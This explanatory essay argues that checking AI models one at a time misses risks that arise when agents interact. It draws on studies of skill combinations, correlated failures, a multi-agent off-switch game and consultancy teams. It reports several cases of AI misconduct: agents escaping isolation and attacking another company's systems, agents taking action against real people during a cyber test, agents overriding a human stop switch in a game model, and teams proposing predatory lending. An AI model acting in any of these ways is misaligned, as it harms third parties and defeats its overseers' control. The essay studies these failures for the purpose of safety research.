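# Why overseeing AI models one at a time misses rogue agents and unplanned interactions between models

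## What does single-model oversight check, and what does it assume?

Single-model oversight means training, testing, monitoring and regulating AI one model, or one run of a model, at a time. Most AI safety work takes this form. A developer trains a model to behave well, tests it, adds filters, monitors it in use and keeps a way to stop it. The approach dates from chatbots, where one person types and one model answers, and it has worked reasonably well for them. But companies now also use models to buy goods, write software and exchange messages with other models, sometimes with thousands of copies running at once. This has led to two problems that checks on a single model can miss: AI systems that act outside the authority people gave them, and groups of models that behave in ways none of their members does alone.

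### The terms, in one purchase

A company that needs printer paper might give the job to software built on a *model*. Here the model is a large language model, a very large file of numbers that a developer produced by training and that is used to turn one stretch of text into the next. The company uses a running copy of the model, called an *instance*. Copies cost little. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a developer can spread the vast cost of training over millions of instances, which is one reason to expect many of them.

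An instance becomes an *agent* when somebody gives it tools and a goal, which it pursues over many steps. This agent has a web browser, a payment account and an instruction to buy 500 boxes of paper for under $20,000. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, divide an agent into four parts: the language model that plans, a part that takes in text or images from the surroundings, a part that operates tools, and a memory. The agent's work on this order from start to stop, including its record, is a *run*. The company is the *operator*, which deploys the agent and is responsible for it.

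The paper supplier also has an agent, which quotes prices and grants discounts. Once the two agents start trading offers, they form a *multi-agent system*, meaning several agents that affect one another, whether or not anyone planned it. Nobody designed this one, and it has two operators and possibly two developers, or one if both companies rent the same model. The buyer's record of the negotiation contains none of the seller's agent's reasoning.

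### The usual checks

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sorts a large developer's safeguards by stage. During research, the developer keeps models in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments). When it deploys a model internally, for its own use, it tests the model's alignment and monitors it closely. After release, it guards against misuse and misalignment at scale. The same few checks recur across these stages, but they don't all examine the same thing.

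Alignment training changes the model itself. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) defines alignment as making AI systems "behave as intended and responsive to human oversight". In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers and the training shifts the model towards the ones they prefer. Constitutional AI replaces many of those human judgements with a written list of principles. Both methods produce one set of model weights, which every instance of the model shares.

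Tests before release also assess individual models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) rates one model, Astra, at the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that with suitable tools and access it can find new security holes in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human direction. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* likewise applies its risk assessments to "covered models". To learn how a model behaves, rather than what it can do, testers mostly use benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored tasks. According to *Alignment Backfire* (2026), the dominant method looks at a single model's responses to isolated prompts. Benchmarks for agents also let the model act. Li and colleagues found 40 of these, most of them in sandboxed and constrained settings.

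Refusals and filters examine only one request or intended action at a time. In a 2025 essay for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Vincent Boulanin, Alexander Blanchard and Diego Lopes da Silva list the common safeguards of this kind, which are training a model to refuse harmful requests, using a second model to check an agent's next action in advance, and firewalls against attack. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, argue that refusal is the wrong tool for agents. A chatbot's harm is in its text, where a model can learn to recognise it, but the harm from an agent's action often depends on who authorised it. A $20,000 transfer to a paper supplier is a purchase if the company approved it and a loss if it did not, though the instruction may be worded identically in both cases. Li and Zhao also claim that refusal training makes agents less capable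 and still leaves them exploitable, but their point about authority does not depend on this much broader claim.

Monitoring examines a run. The UK AI Security Institute's *The monitorability of frontier AI systems* (2026) describes it as using a system's actions, outputs and any other available evidence to detect mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies. Much of the best evidence is in the chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model produces before it acts. Reading this reasoning takes a lot of computing power. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports the company's own figure for its monitoring system, which uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the runs it monitors. The system once covered only the highest-risk runs but now covers all use of Astra. Even a monitor that reads every run may read them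 one at a time. To catch a pattern spread across many runs that are each harmless on their own, a developer needs cross-run monitoring, which examines the runs together.

Shutting down a model means stopping the jobs that run it. OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, describes a central system that tracks every model workload on the company's research infrastructure and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the system itself goes down, model output stops as well. But it works only on machines that OpenAI runs, so it can't find a copy of a model on someone else's computer.

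### Four assumptions

Put together, these checks give good grounds for calling a deployment safe if four things are true:

1. The model is in its operator's custody: it runs where the operator can see it and stop it.
2. Runs are independent, so that what happens in one does not depend on what happens in another.
3. Behaviour in tests predicts behaviour in use.
4. Safe parts make a safe whole.

Monitoring and shutdown both require the developer to have custody of the model. This requirement is easy to overlook because it always holds for an ordinary chatbot. The model sits on the developer's servers, every conversation passes through them, and the developer can cut any conversation off. Developers give up custody when they publish a model's weights (the file of numbers that defines it), but they can also lose it without publishing, if an agent reaches systems that nobody meant it to reach.

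Independence matters when reviewers combine the results of separate checks. Suppose an agent misses one forged invoice in a hundred. If three such agents check every invoice and their errors are independent, all three miss the same forgery one time in a million. If the three are instances of one model and share a blind spot, they can all miss it as often as one time in a hundred, in which case the second and third checks add nothing. Similarly, a developer who passes a thousand runs one by one can treat the results as a verdict on the whole only if the runs are independent of each other.

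Results from agent-safety benchmarks give some reason to doubt that tests predict how a model will behave in use. Li and colleagues ran twelve models through four benchmarks and found no sign that the benchmarks ranked the models in a similar order. Kendall's W, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for no agreement, was 0.10 (p = 0.94). The benchmarks cover different risks, so any of them could still measure its own risks well. But an operator who picks the "safest" model from one ranking has little reason to expect it to be the safest in other respects, and the purchasing agent will face situations that no benchmark contains.

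To assume that safe parts make a safe whole is to assume that safety *composes*, where a property composes if the whole has it whenever every part does. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) calls this the prevailing assumption in AI safety research and disputes it. Current practice probably depends on the assumption, though perhaps not many researchers would defend it. The direct evidence is recent and goes against it. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) concludes that alignment "does not compose by default", and *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about teams of Anthropic's Claude models, the only family it tests. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) is sympathetic to this conclusion but notes that none of the studies it reviews established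 that the individual agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. The experiments are therefore about models that have flaws, and they leave open whether flawless parts would make a flawless whole.

### Why the field grew up around one model and one user

According to *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), researchers focused on single models because they assumed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive as a single system from a single institution. AGI here means a system able to do any task that people routinely do. Under that assumption, it makes sense to build methods for one system, and the paper includes human feedback, constitutional AI and chain-of-thought monitoring among such methods. It warns that general ability may instead appear first in a group of agents. In its example, one agent delegates the work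 of producing a financial report, a second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, a fourth runs the analysis, and the first writes the report. None of them could produce the report alone, so testing each agent separately would not reveal the group's ability.

Hammond and colleagues offer more mundane reasons for starting with single models. When they wrote, in early 2025, systems of many advanced agents were rare, and those that existed often ran in tightly controlled places such as automated warehouses. Making even one advanced AI system safe was also an unsolved problem, and still is, so it was reasonable to start with the simpler case. The SIPRI essay adds an institutional obstacle. Studying how agents from different companies interact means testing them together, and no framework at the time required or enabled the companies to do that.

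*Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting mindset most fully. In its account, the safety of language models rests on a supervised conversation between one human and one AI, controlled through prompts and output filters. The paper calls these controls "pointwise" because each governs how one instance responds to one input. They also assume that behaviour is observable, so that an overseer can see what matters, and stationary, so that it doesn't change over time. Both assumptions become doubtful when models talk to each other. The seller's message becomes the buyer's input, the buyer's reply becomes the seller's input, and small deviations can grow with each exchange even though every message passes the filter.

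Bisconti and colleagues call the danger "emergent systemic risk" and define it by three conditions: single-model evaluations cannot observe it, it arises from the structure and dynamics of the interaction, and it makes the system less safe, reliable or accountable. Single-model tests therefore miss it by definition. Bisconti and colleagues still need to show that important risks fit the definition, and for this they rely on other people's experiments. They describe their framework as conceptual and preliminary, and say they have not yet tested it.

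### Rogue AI and emergent interaction

*Rogue AI* is an AI system acting outside the authority its developer or operator gave it. The term doesn't imply that the system is malicious or that it wants anything. In August 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had taken sustained action against real people, beyond the scope of their task. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) counts this as one of several such cases across the sector. Another is the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that in that attack OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised another company's systems.

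Such cases strain custody. The operator started these runs and had every right to stop them, but the harm fell on people and machines outside its control. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, then tightened internet access and added real-time monitoring of evaluations before it resumed most of its work. These measures serve to regain custody, and retraining a model would not have provided them.

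*Emergent interaction* is group behaviour that nobody designed and that no member shows alone. Hammond and colleagues describe a harmless case from 2011, when two simple pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other's prices until both listed a biology textbook at $24 million. The case strains the assumption of independence, because each program's next price depended on the other's last one. Someone who examined only one of the programs, with an ordinary competitor, might have seen nothing odd.

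A runaway price is one example of a failure between agents. Hammond and colleagues distinguish three kinds of failure, based on the agents' goals and whether people want the agents to cooperate.

*Miscoordination* is failure among agents that share a goal. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on American driving rules and another on Indian rules. Cars pull over for an ambulance to the right under the American rules and to the left under the Indian ones. The researchers then put both copies on the same simulated road. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations (77.5%), compared with 2 of 40 (5%) for copies without this training. The researchers chose the rules to clash, so the failure rate doesn't estimate how often this happens in real traffic, but it shows that two models can each follow their training correctly and still block the ambulance.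 Better communication between agents should fix many such cases, as the researchers expect, but it should help less when agents have only seconds to decide.

*Conflict* occurs when agents with different goals fail to cooperate, although another outcome would have left at least one of them better off and none worse off. Alignment with the user can be part of the problem. An assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town, so that its user can choose later, serves that user well at the expense of other diners. Hammond and colleagues cite GovSim, a benchmark in which language models share a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Of the 15 models tested in 2024, the best kept the resource from collapse only 54% of the time. Today's models may well do better, but the incentive to take a little more than one's share does not come from a lack of intelligence.

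*Collusion* is cooperation where people want competition. German petrol stations began to adopt price-setting algorithms widely in 2017. In areas with two competing stations, adoption raised margins over the wholesale price by 28%, which Hammond and colleagues consider strong evidence that the algorithms had learned to keep prices up together. They inferred this from prices, and the programs were much simpler than today's agents. Still, someone inspecting the software at either station would have found a program working as intended, setting prices based on past prices, the weather and what the competitor charged.

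## Why can a group of safe models be unsafe?

Drivers paid more even though the pricing programs at both petrol stations worked as intended. Groups of AI agents can fail in at least four ways that checking each agent alone would miss. The agents can combine abilities that are harmless separately, compete for something they share, fail at the same time, or give each other reasons to override the person in charge. A group can have any one of these problems without the others, and fixing one may not help with the rest.

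### Abilities combine

Suppose a company runs two agents. One can read the payroll files but can't send anything outside the company. The other emails suppliers but can't read the files. Neither can leak the payroll alone, but together they can if the first agent is able to pass messages to the second.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) formalizes this observation. It starts with a set of abilities, some of them forbidden, and a list of rules of the form "anyone who has all of these abilities can also get that one". The *closure* of a set A, written cl(A), is everything one can reach from A by applying the rules until nothing new appears. A is safe if cl(A) contains no forbidden abilities. The paper proves that two safe sets can have an unsafe union.

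The proof needs only three abilities (a, b and c) and the rule that a and b together yield c. Ability c is forbidden.

- An agent with only a can reach nothing else: cl({a}) = {a}, which is safe.
- An agent with only b can reach nothing else: cl({b}) = {b}, which is also safe.
- Together they have cl({a, b}) = {a, b, c}, which contains c and is unsafe.

In the payroll example, a is reading the files, b is sending email and c is the leak.

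The problem arises only because the rule needs two inputs together. If every rule needed just one, any chain of rules leading to c would start from a single ability. An agent with that ability could follow the chain alone, so checking that agent would reveal c. Spera measured how often real tasks include steps with several prerequisites. Of 900 recorded tasks from two public benchmarks for tool-using agents, 42.6% had at least one such step. These steps are therefore common, but the result doesn't show that many of them lead to dangerous outcomes.

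In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) looked for dangerous combinations of *skills*, which are add-ons that give an agent new abilities, such as reading files or sending data over a network. They downloaded 1,520 skills from ClawHub, a public registry, and used a program to label each with the abilities it seemed to grant. They also listed ten forbidden combinations of abilities, such as reading files and sending data out. Individually, 651 of the skills contained no forbidden combination. Of the 211,575 possible pairs of these 651 skills, 47,075 (22%) had at least one forbidden combination when their abilities were pooled.

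The 22% figure greatly overstates the danger, and Wang and colleagues present it only as an upper bound. Their program matches patterns in text as well as in code, so a skill whose documentation only mentions sending data can count as able to send it. The 47,075 flagged pairs produced 78,878 matches, because one pair can match several forbidden combinations. To estimate how many matches were valid, they sampled 20 for each of the ten combinations, had two language models give an opinion on each match, and left the final decision to one person. After weighting for how common each combination was, they estimated that 18.2% of the matches were valid, with a 95% confidence interval from 11.3% to 27.4%.

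This figure is the share of flagged matches that survived the audit, not the share of skill pairs that are dangerous. Applying it to all 78,878 matches gives about 14,400 valid ones. Every dangerous pair must have at least one valid match, so on this estimate at most 6.8% of all pairs are dangerous. Wang and colleagues estimate that 4.05% of pairs, or about 8,600, are dangerous, assuming that the matches belonging to one pair are as likely to be valid as matches in general.

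Even the lower figure depends on little data. Reading files plus sending data out accounts for 43% of all matches, and the audit found only 2 valid cases among the 20 it checked for that combination. Two more valid cases would have raised the overall rate from 18% to over 22%. The auditor also saw the language models' assessments before deciding. Still, if 4% of pairs are dangerous, an agent with ten skills picked at random from the 651 would have, on average, about two dangerous pairs among its 45. The study did not look at the roughly 46 million possible triples.

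An agent that could do something harmful may still refuse to. Wang and colleagues gave three Claude models the same harmful request, along with pairs of skills that together made it possible. Haiku 4.5 issued every step in all nine trials. Sonnet 4.6 refused in all nine, and Opus 4.7 issued only the first step in eight and refused in the other. The researchers then tested six models from other developers, keeping the request fixed and changing the installed skills. The models agreed in 11 of 18 trials with the dangerous pair, 12 of 18 with an unrelated pair, and 17 of 18 with no skills at all, so the dangerous pair did not make them more willing. This comparison could only measure willingness because the models had no working tools. An agent's skills determine what it can do, but whether it does it seems to depend mostly on the model's training.

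The abilities combine automatically in the case so far, which is one agent with two add-ons. Two separate agents must also pass something between them, and either could refuse. Refusing is harder when each agent sees only a harmless piece of the work. Will Anderson's essay for the Cooperative AI Foundation, *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), cites an espionage campaign, disclosed by Anthropic in November 2025, in which a hacking group spread its work over several Claude agents and the safeguards on individual agents did not stop it. An agent's abilities can also combine with people's. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* gives the example of a group that might give up attacking an unfamiliar computer system for lack of expertise. A well-behaved assistant could keep the attack going by explaining how the system is built or how to read its logs, and each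 answer would be permissible on its own.

### Incentives clash

Agents can also harm one another without pooling anything. Suppose ten agents, each with a different operator, share a service that can answer 100 requests a minute. Each agent sends 10 requests a minute, and all of them are answered. Then one agent doubles its rate to 20. The service now receives 110 requests a minute, and if it answers them in proportion, that agent gets about 18 answers and each of the others gets about 9. If the other nine agents find that their work has slowed and double their rates too, the service receives 200 requests a minute and still answers 100. Each agent is back to 10 answers a minute, and half of all requests fail.

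No agent can fix this alone. If one goes back to 10 requests while the others stay at 20, its share drops to 10/190, about 5%. If 10 and 20 are the only choices, this is a *Nash equilibrium*, a state in which no agent gains by changing only its own behaviour. If higher rates are possible and extra requests carry no penalty, the escalation may continue past 20.

When tested alone on the service, an agent that doubles its request rate finishes sooner, and an evaluator might well give it credit for persistence. Training it to serve its operator more faithfully would not help, because doubling the rate does serve the operator. A limit on each customer's requests would solve the problem, and many real services have one. But the service sets that limit, so a developer who examines only the model can't tell whether it exists.

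*Worse Together* (2026) found that giving each user a separate agent can itself create coordination problems and make the group's results worse. The study lists several resources that different people's agents already share. Jobs from many users wait for the same machines on computing clusters, code changes wait in merge queues to join a shared program, and several people's agents can add food to one group order on DoorDash, a delivery service. The software cases will probably matter most, given a projection cited in the study that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would write over 20% of public code changes on GitHub by the end of 2026. Appointing a lead agent might help, but systems that arise on their own may have no one to appoint one.

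### Failures correlate

If 1,000 agents each have a 1% chance of failing on a given day, the expected number of failures that day is 10, whether or not the failures are correlated. If the agents fail independently, the daily count stays close to 10 and exceeds 30 less than once in ten million days. If their failures are perfectly correlated, no agent fails on 99 days out of 100, and all 1,000 fail on the remaining day.

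A test of one agent can't tell these cases apart, because the agent fails 1% of the time in both. Repeating the test under fresh conditions each time only measures the 1% more precisely. What differs is the spread of the total. For n agents that each fail with probability p, and whose failures have correlation ρ between any two of them, the variance of the number of failures is

np(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

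With 1,000 agents and no correlation between their failures, the standard deviation is about 3. A correlation of 0.1 raises it to about 32, and perfect correlation to almost 100. An operator who can clean up after 30 failures a day is well prepared if the agents fail independently, but may be badly unprepared if their failures are even slightly correlated.

Copies of one model can share a blind spot, like the three invoice checkers. Anderson describes two routes by which harmful aims could also reach many agents. They can pass between agents through messages, or arise separately in agents that read the same thing, such as a company's shared code. This is a danger of *context-dependent misalignment*, meaning harmful aims that appear only in some situations. Anderson therefore recommends that a monitor be a different model from the agents it watches, ideally from a different family. Anderson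 also cites evidence against the first route from Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), who found that the spread of misaligned ideas between agents is currently easy to mitigate.

Researchers have measured correlated errors mainly in forecasting and programming. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that when copies of the same model answered the same questions, their errors had an average correlation of 0.68. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent forecasters:

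N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ] = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68) ≈ 1.4.

Ten copies were therefore equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. A simulated market of ten such agents got 67.6% of questions right, no better than the 70.2% that one agent got alone.

Using models from different companies may help less than hoped. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, with a Claude and a Gemini model on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations between 0.74 and 0.82 in their errors. These figures probably overstate how far the models share flaws, because the study defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome. A surprising event therefore pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction, even when the forecasters reasoned well. Two 2025 studies reviewed in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026)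 provide better evidence. They found that models from different providers choose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict, which is harder to explain by bad luck.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues with twelve models and 224 programming problems. Programs by different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. A majority vote among five programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have with independent errors. The same review cites a finding that errors become more correlated as models become more capable. If this holds generally, better models will fail less often, but when one does fail, others will be more likely to fail in the same way.

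These studies measured wrong forecasts and failed tests, which are only stand-ins for harmful behaviour. Perfect correlation is also an extreme case, because copies of a model work on different tasks and their output is partly random. A developer who finds a shared flaw can fix it in every copy at once, but it is difficult to find the flaw before it causes harm.

### Willingness to be corrected may not carry over

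An agent is *corrigible* if it lets people oversee it, change it and switch it off. A result in game theory shows that a group of corrigible agents need not itself be corrigible.

The result builds on *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017), which models a single agent. The agent can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for a person to approve or stop the action. It doesn't know how much the action is worth to the person. Suppose the value is +10 or −10 with equal probability. Acting at once is then worth 0 on average, the same as switching off. If the agent waits, a person who knows the value approves the action if it is good and stops it if it is bad, so waiting is worth 5 on average. Uncertainty about what people want thus gives the agent a reason to keep its off switch.

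Real overseers make mistakes, which makes waiting less attractive. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, describe the agent's belief about the action's value as a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A number β measures how erratic the overseer is, from near 0 for someone who always picks the better option to very large values for someone who picks at random. They prove that a single agent is corrigible exactly when

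|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β.

The agent waits if it is uncertain enough. It acts or switches itself off if it is confident or the overseer is erratic. With σ = 1 and β = 1, it waits when μ is between −0.5 and 0.5.

Agrawal and colleagues then add a second agent. A firm is considering two advertising campaigns, and each agent controls one. An agent can wait for the marketing manager's decision, scrap its campaign for good, or launch it, overriding the manager's stop switch. If both campaigns run, the firm splits its budget 40/60, and its profit is 0.4 times what the first would earn alone plus 0.6 times what the second would. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other to lose 0.48, with σ = 1 and β = 1. Each cell in the table gives the profit agent 1 expects, then the profit agent 2 expects.

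| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 scraps |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 launches** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **Agent 1 scraps** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

Each agent is corrigible by itself. If agent 2 has scrapped its campaign, agent 1 waits, because the expected value is 0.49 for waiting and 0.48 for launching. The same is true with the roles reversed.

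When both campaigns are possible, both agents waiting is not an equilibrium. If agent 2 waits, agent 1 does better to launch (0.41 against 0.39). Once agent 1 launches, agent 2 also does better to launch (0.10 against 0.03). Agent 1 then has no reason to go back to waiting, which would give it −0.18 instead of −0.10. Both launching is the only Nash equilibrium in which neither agent randomizes, although both expect much more if both wait. Agent 1 launches to prevent the manager from running only campaign 2, which agent 1 expects to lose money.

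Whether a group of corrigible agents stays corrigible depends on how their payoffs combine. Agrawal and colleagues prove that it does, for any number of agents, when the value of joint action is the sum of the separate values. Small departures from a sum can break this result. Suppose an agent expects 0.4 from its own action, which is within the 0.5 limit for waiting, but it and another agent acting together bring a bonus of 0.15. If the other agent acts, the first agent's contribution rises to 0.55, and it no longer waits.

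It is unclear how much this means for real systems. The model has one overseer, who knows the true value of every option but sometimes chooses badly. The agents decide simultaneously, can't communicate, keep fixed beliefs and know each other's beliefs. They can also override the stop switch, which a well-built shutdown system would prevent. The advertising example is also very close to the boundary, since 0.48 is barely under 0.5 and some of the decisive differences are one or two hundredths. Agrawal and colleagues say the failure appears across many other ways of combining payoffs, but they leave most of that evidence to a longer version of the paper.

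An earlier version by Agrawal and colleagues uses a looser example to illustrate the role of mistrust. Two countries' cyber-defence systems face the same threat. If both systems wait for human approval, each side gets a payoff of 6. If both act without waiting, each side gets 3, and a side whose system waits while the other acts gets 2. Both waiting is an equilibrium, but so is both acting. If one country expects its rival's system to act, it does better by letting its own act too, even though both countries would get more if both systems waited.

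Designers may be able to avoid such outcomes. In *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025) made the agents in a similar model uncertain about which game they were playing and how rational the human was. In certain cases, this uncertainty was enough to make the agents corrigible. It is unclear whether anyone could reliably give a language model such beliefs.

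### The patchwork AGI hypothesis

Tomašev and colleagues suggest that general intelligence may first appear in a group of agents whose abilities combine. They call this the *patchwork AGI hypothesis*, and their financial-report example illustrates it on a small scale.

The argument is that networks of specialized models can form without anyone intending it, mainly for economic reasons. The most capable model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses buy cheaper models that are good enough, and this creates a market for specialists. Common standards let the specialists find one another and hand over work. People can fill the remaining gaps, for example by doing physical tasks for the network.

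If this is right, danger thresholds set for each model could fail. A developer tests a new model and applies stricter safeguards if its abilities pass a certain level, as OpenAI did when it rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity. But a network of agents could pass that level without anyone releasing a new model. Tomašev and colleagues point out that this could happen suddenly, through better software for dividing work among existing agents, or gradually, as skills accumulate. Each agent would stay below the threshold, so no model's test result would change.

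The paper's figures on what agents can do are out of date. It puts the limit for most models at software tasks of under three hours, but agents now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This weakens the prediction that general intelligence will appear in a group *first*, because a model that can do more alone depends less on other models. The point about thresholds doesn't rely on that prediction, since strong agents can also achieve more together than apart. But it is still a hypothesis, and the paper doesn't measure any network's general ability. Tomašev and colleagues also want each agent to be aligned, and they suggest that a network might be easier to govern than one powerful model because overseers can regulate the exchanges between its members.

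### How far the argument goes

Spera's theorem is mathematically slight, as Spera acknowledges, calling the counterexample "intentionally minimal" and noting that the phenomenon is familiar from logic. Security researchers have studied for decades how harmless permissions can add up to a dangerous one. Wang and colleagues cite McCullough's 1988 proof that two systems can each keep their secrets separately but fail to do so once connected. Spera concludes that checking parts separately gives no formal guarantee about the whole. This is true, but nobody has a formal guarantee for a single large language model either, so the practical question is how often combinations go wrong.

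The theorem shows only that a group of safe models can be unsafe. The best estimate of how often this happens is Wang and colleagues' 4%, which applies to pairs of add-ons and depends on one auditor. The other problems have no comparable figure. The shared service is an invented example, the correlations come from forecasts and code, and the off-switch result comes from a simplified model. Experiments on real groups of models, some of which found conformity and collusion, can fill part of this gap, but they don't all test the same thing. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* notes that in one study an agent counts as aligned if it follows its own default position, while another uses models trained on Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written principles for the model.

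Some researchers go further and argue that the design of the group matters and the alignment of its members doesn't, which is roughly the position of *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*. The paper reports that changing the order in which agents take their turns, with the same instructions for each role, changed the outcome dramatically. This is good evidence that order matters, but it doesn't show that alignment is unimportant. In Wang and colleagues' trials, one Claude model issued every step of the harmful task each time and another always refused, even though the request and the skills were the same.

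Making individual models safer still lowers the risk, though by different amounts for different problems. In Spera's model, taking an ability away from an agent can never make a safe group unsafe. If 1,000 agents always fail on the same days, reducing each agent's failure rate from 1% to 0.1% makes those days ten times rarer, but all 1,000 still fail together. Better alignment with operators probably helps least where incentives conflict, because an agent that serves its operator more faithfully has, if anything, more reason to double its requests.

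## What do groups of agents do that one agent does not?

The most direct test is to give the same job to one agent and to a team running the same model. Shen and colleagues did this in April 2026, using 12 tasks in which the most profitable option is also harmful. Other researchers have put agents together in a market, a shared codebase or a chat channel and observed their behaviour. These experiments can show that a behaviour occurs, but they are weaker evidence that a single agent would have avoided it.

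### A consultant and a consultancy

In ten of the tasks, the AI acts as a business consultancy and writes a proposal for a client. Each of these is based on a real case in which a US federal agency took action, such as the lending discrimination for which Countrywide Financial paid $335 million. In the other two, the AI writes software. One program recommends news articles, and the other decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

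The main experiment used Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model from 2025. The consultancy's agents acted as managers, specialists and interns who emailed one another, and one of them wrote the final proposal. The researchers gave the single agent a list of the same roles and told it to imagine the firm's discussions before writing, so role-play alone should not explain a difference. Seven language models from several developers then scored each proposal for business value and for ethics, which here meant following Claude's constitution. The researchers needed no judges for the software because they could run it and count the results.

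On average, the teams scored higher than single agents for business and lower for ethics. In one task, a bank wants to earn more from consumer loans and mentions that its most profitable customers are often poorer households and some minority communities, who refinance often and pay late fees. A single agent refused to target these customers and suggested programmes to improve their finances. A team proposed finding them through zip codes with household incomes below $45,000, steering them towards refinancing, and preparing documents to satisfy regulators. Shen and colleagues report that, on a scale from 0 to 1, the single agent averaged 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics on this task, while the team averaged 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

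Teams score lower on ethics partly because they refuse less often and a refusal gets a near-perfect score, but this explains only a small part of the gap. On the judges' original scale of 1 to 7, single agents were ahead by 2.92 points across the consultancy tasks. Without the refusals, they were ahead by 2.27 points, or 1.59 standard deviations, which is a very large effect. The model judges may also have rewarded cautious wording, so Shen and colleagues asked people to rate 74 proposals by what would happen if a company followed them. The raters, who did not know which proposals came from teams, gave single agents an average of 0.72 and teams 0.38. This gap was half as large as the one the model judges found for the same proposals (0.87 against 1.74 standard deviations). Only one person rated each proposal, and the raters were paid online workers with no special training in ethics, so the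 size of the gap is uncertain, though its direction seems solid.

The transcripts suggest two reasons for the gap. First, dividing the work narrows what each agent considers. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, but agents that only had to project revenue or search the web did their part without mentioning any. Second, other agents ignored the emailed objections and later stopped writing to the agents that had objected, so the agent that wrote the proposal heard mostly from those willing to go along.

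In one of the news recommenders, one agent wrote documentation saying the system would keep misinformation low, while another wrote code that ranked an article higher the more likely it was to be false. Misinformation made up 88% of the top 50 articles, compared with 20% for a single agent on the same task. This may have been a bug. The code somewhat resembles a system for sending suspect articles to fact-checkers, and Shen and colleagues accept that failures of skill can cause failures of alignment. But the team had reviewers who could have caught it. Reviewers generally ran the existing tests and approved the work without checking whether it fitted their own.

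Better training of the individual model removed most of the gap between single agents and teams in two settings, but none of it in a third. With Opus 4.5, released a few months after Opus 4.1, the ethics gap in the consultancy tasks shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 on the 0-to-1 scale, and the gap in the sepsis task shrank from 0.15 to 0.01. In the news task, single agents and teams both improved by 0.21, so the gap stayed at 0.14.

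OpenAI's models showed no consistent gap. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when it worked alone, but that score was based on Anthropic's constitution, which is an unfair standard for an OpenAI model. A second scoring scheme, based on OpenAI's own published rules, found differences in only some tasks. Teams of GPT-5-mini often failed to format their emails correctly. Teamwork seems to make a model's behaviour worse only if the model behaves well alone and is competent enough to work in a team.

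Shen and colleagues sampled 90 consultancies with 3 to 16 agents, some hierarchical and some flat, and found that how the agents were organized had only slight effects. In the software tasks with Opus 4.1, single agents scored about 0.95 for ethics, while teams of two, four or eight agents scored between 0.75 and 0.85.

The study shows that a good result for one agent does not always carry over to a team of its copies, even when nobody is attacking the team and every member has the same goal. It can't show how often teams go wrong in ordinary work, because every task sets profit against ethics.

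### Copies make the same choice

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports experiments on groups of Claude agents. In one, 30 agents started building a computer game at the same moment. Each had to name a branch, which is a separate line of work on the shared code, and 18 chose the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a group to build something impressive, more than half the agents chose either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Although the agents could talk to each other, those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

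A duplicate branch name does little harm, but the same uniformity could be more harmful when agents need to act differently, as one experiment suggests. Agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They soon set up programs that contacted the system 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117 jobs, or about 20,500 requests per job accepted.

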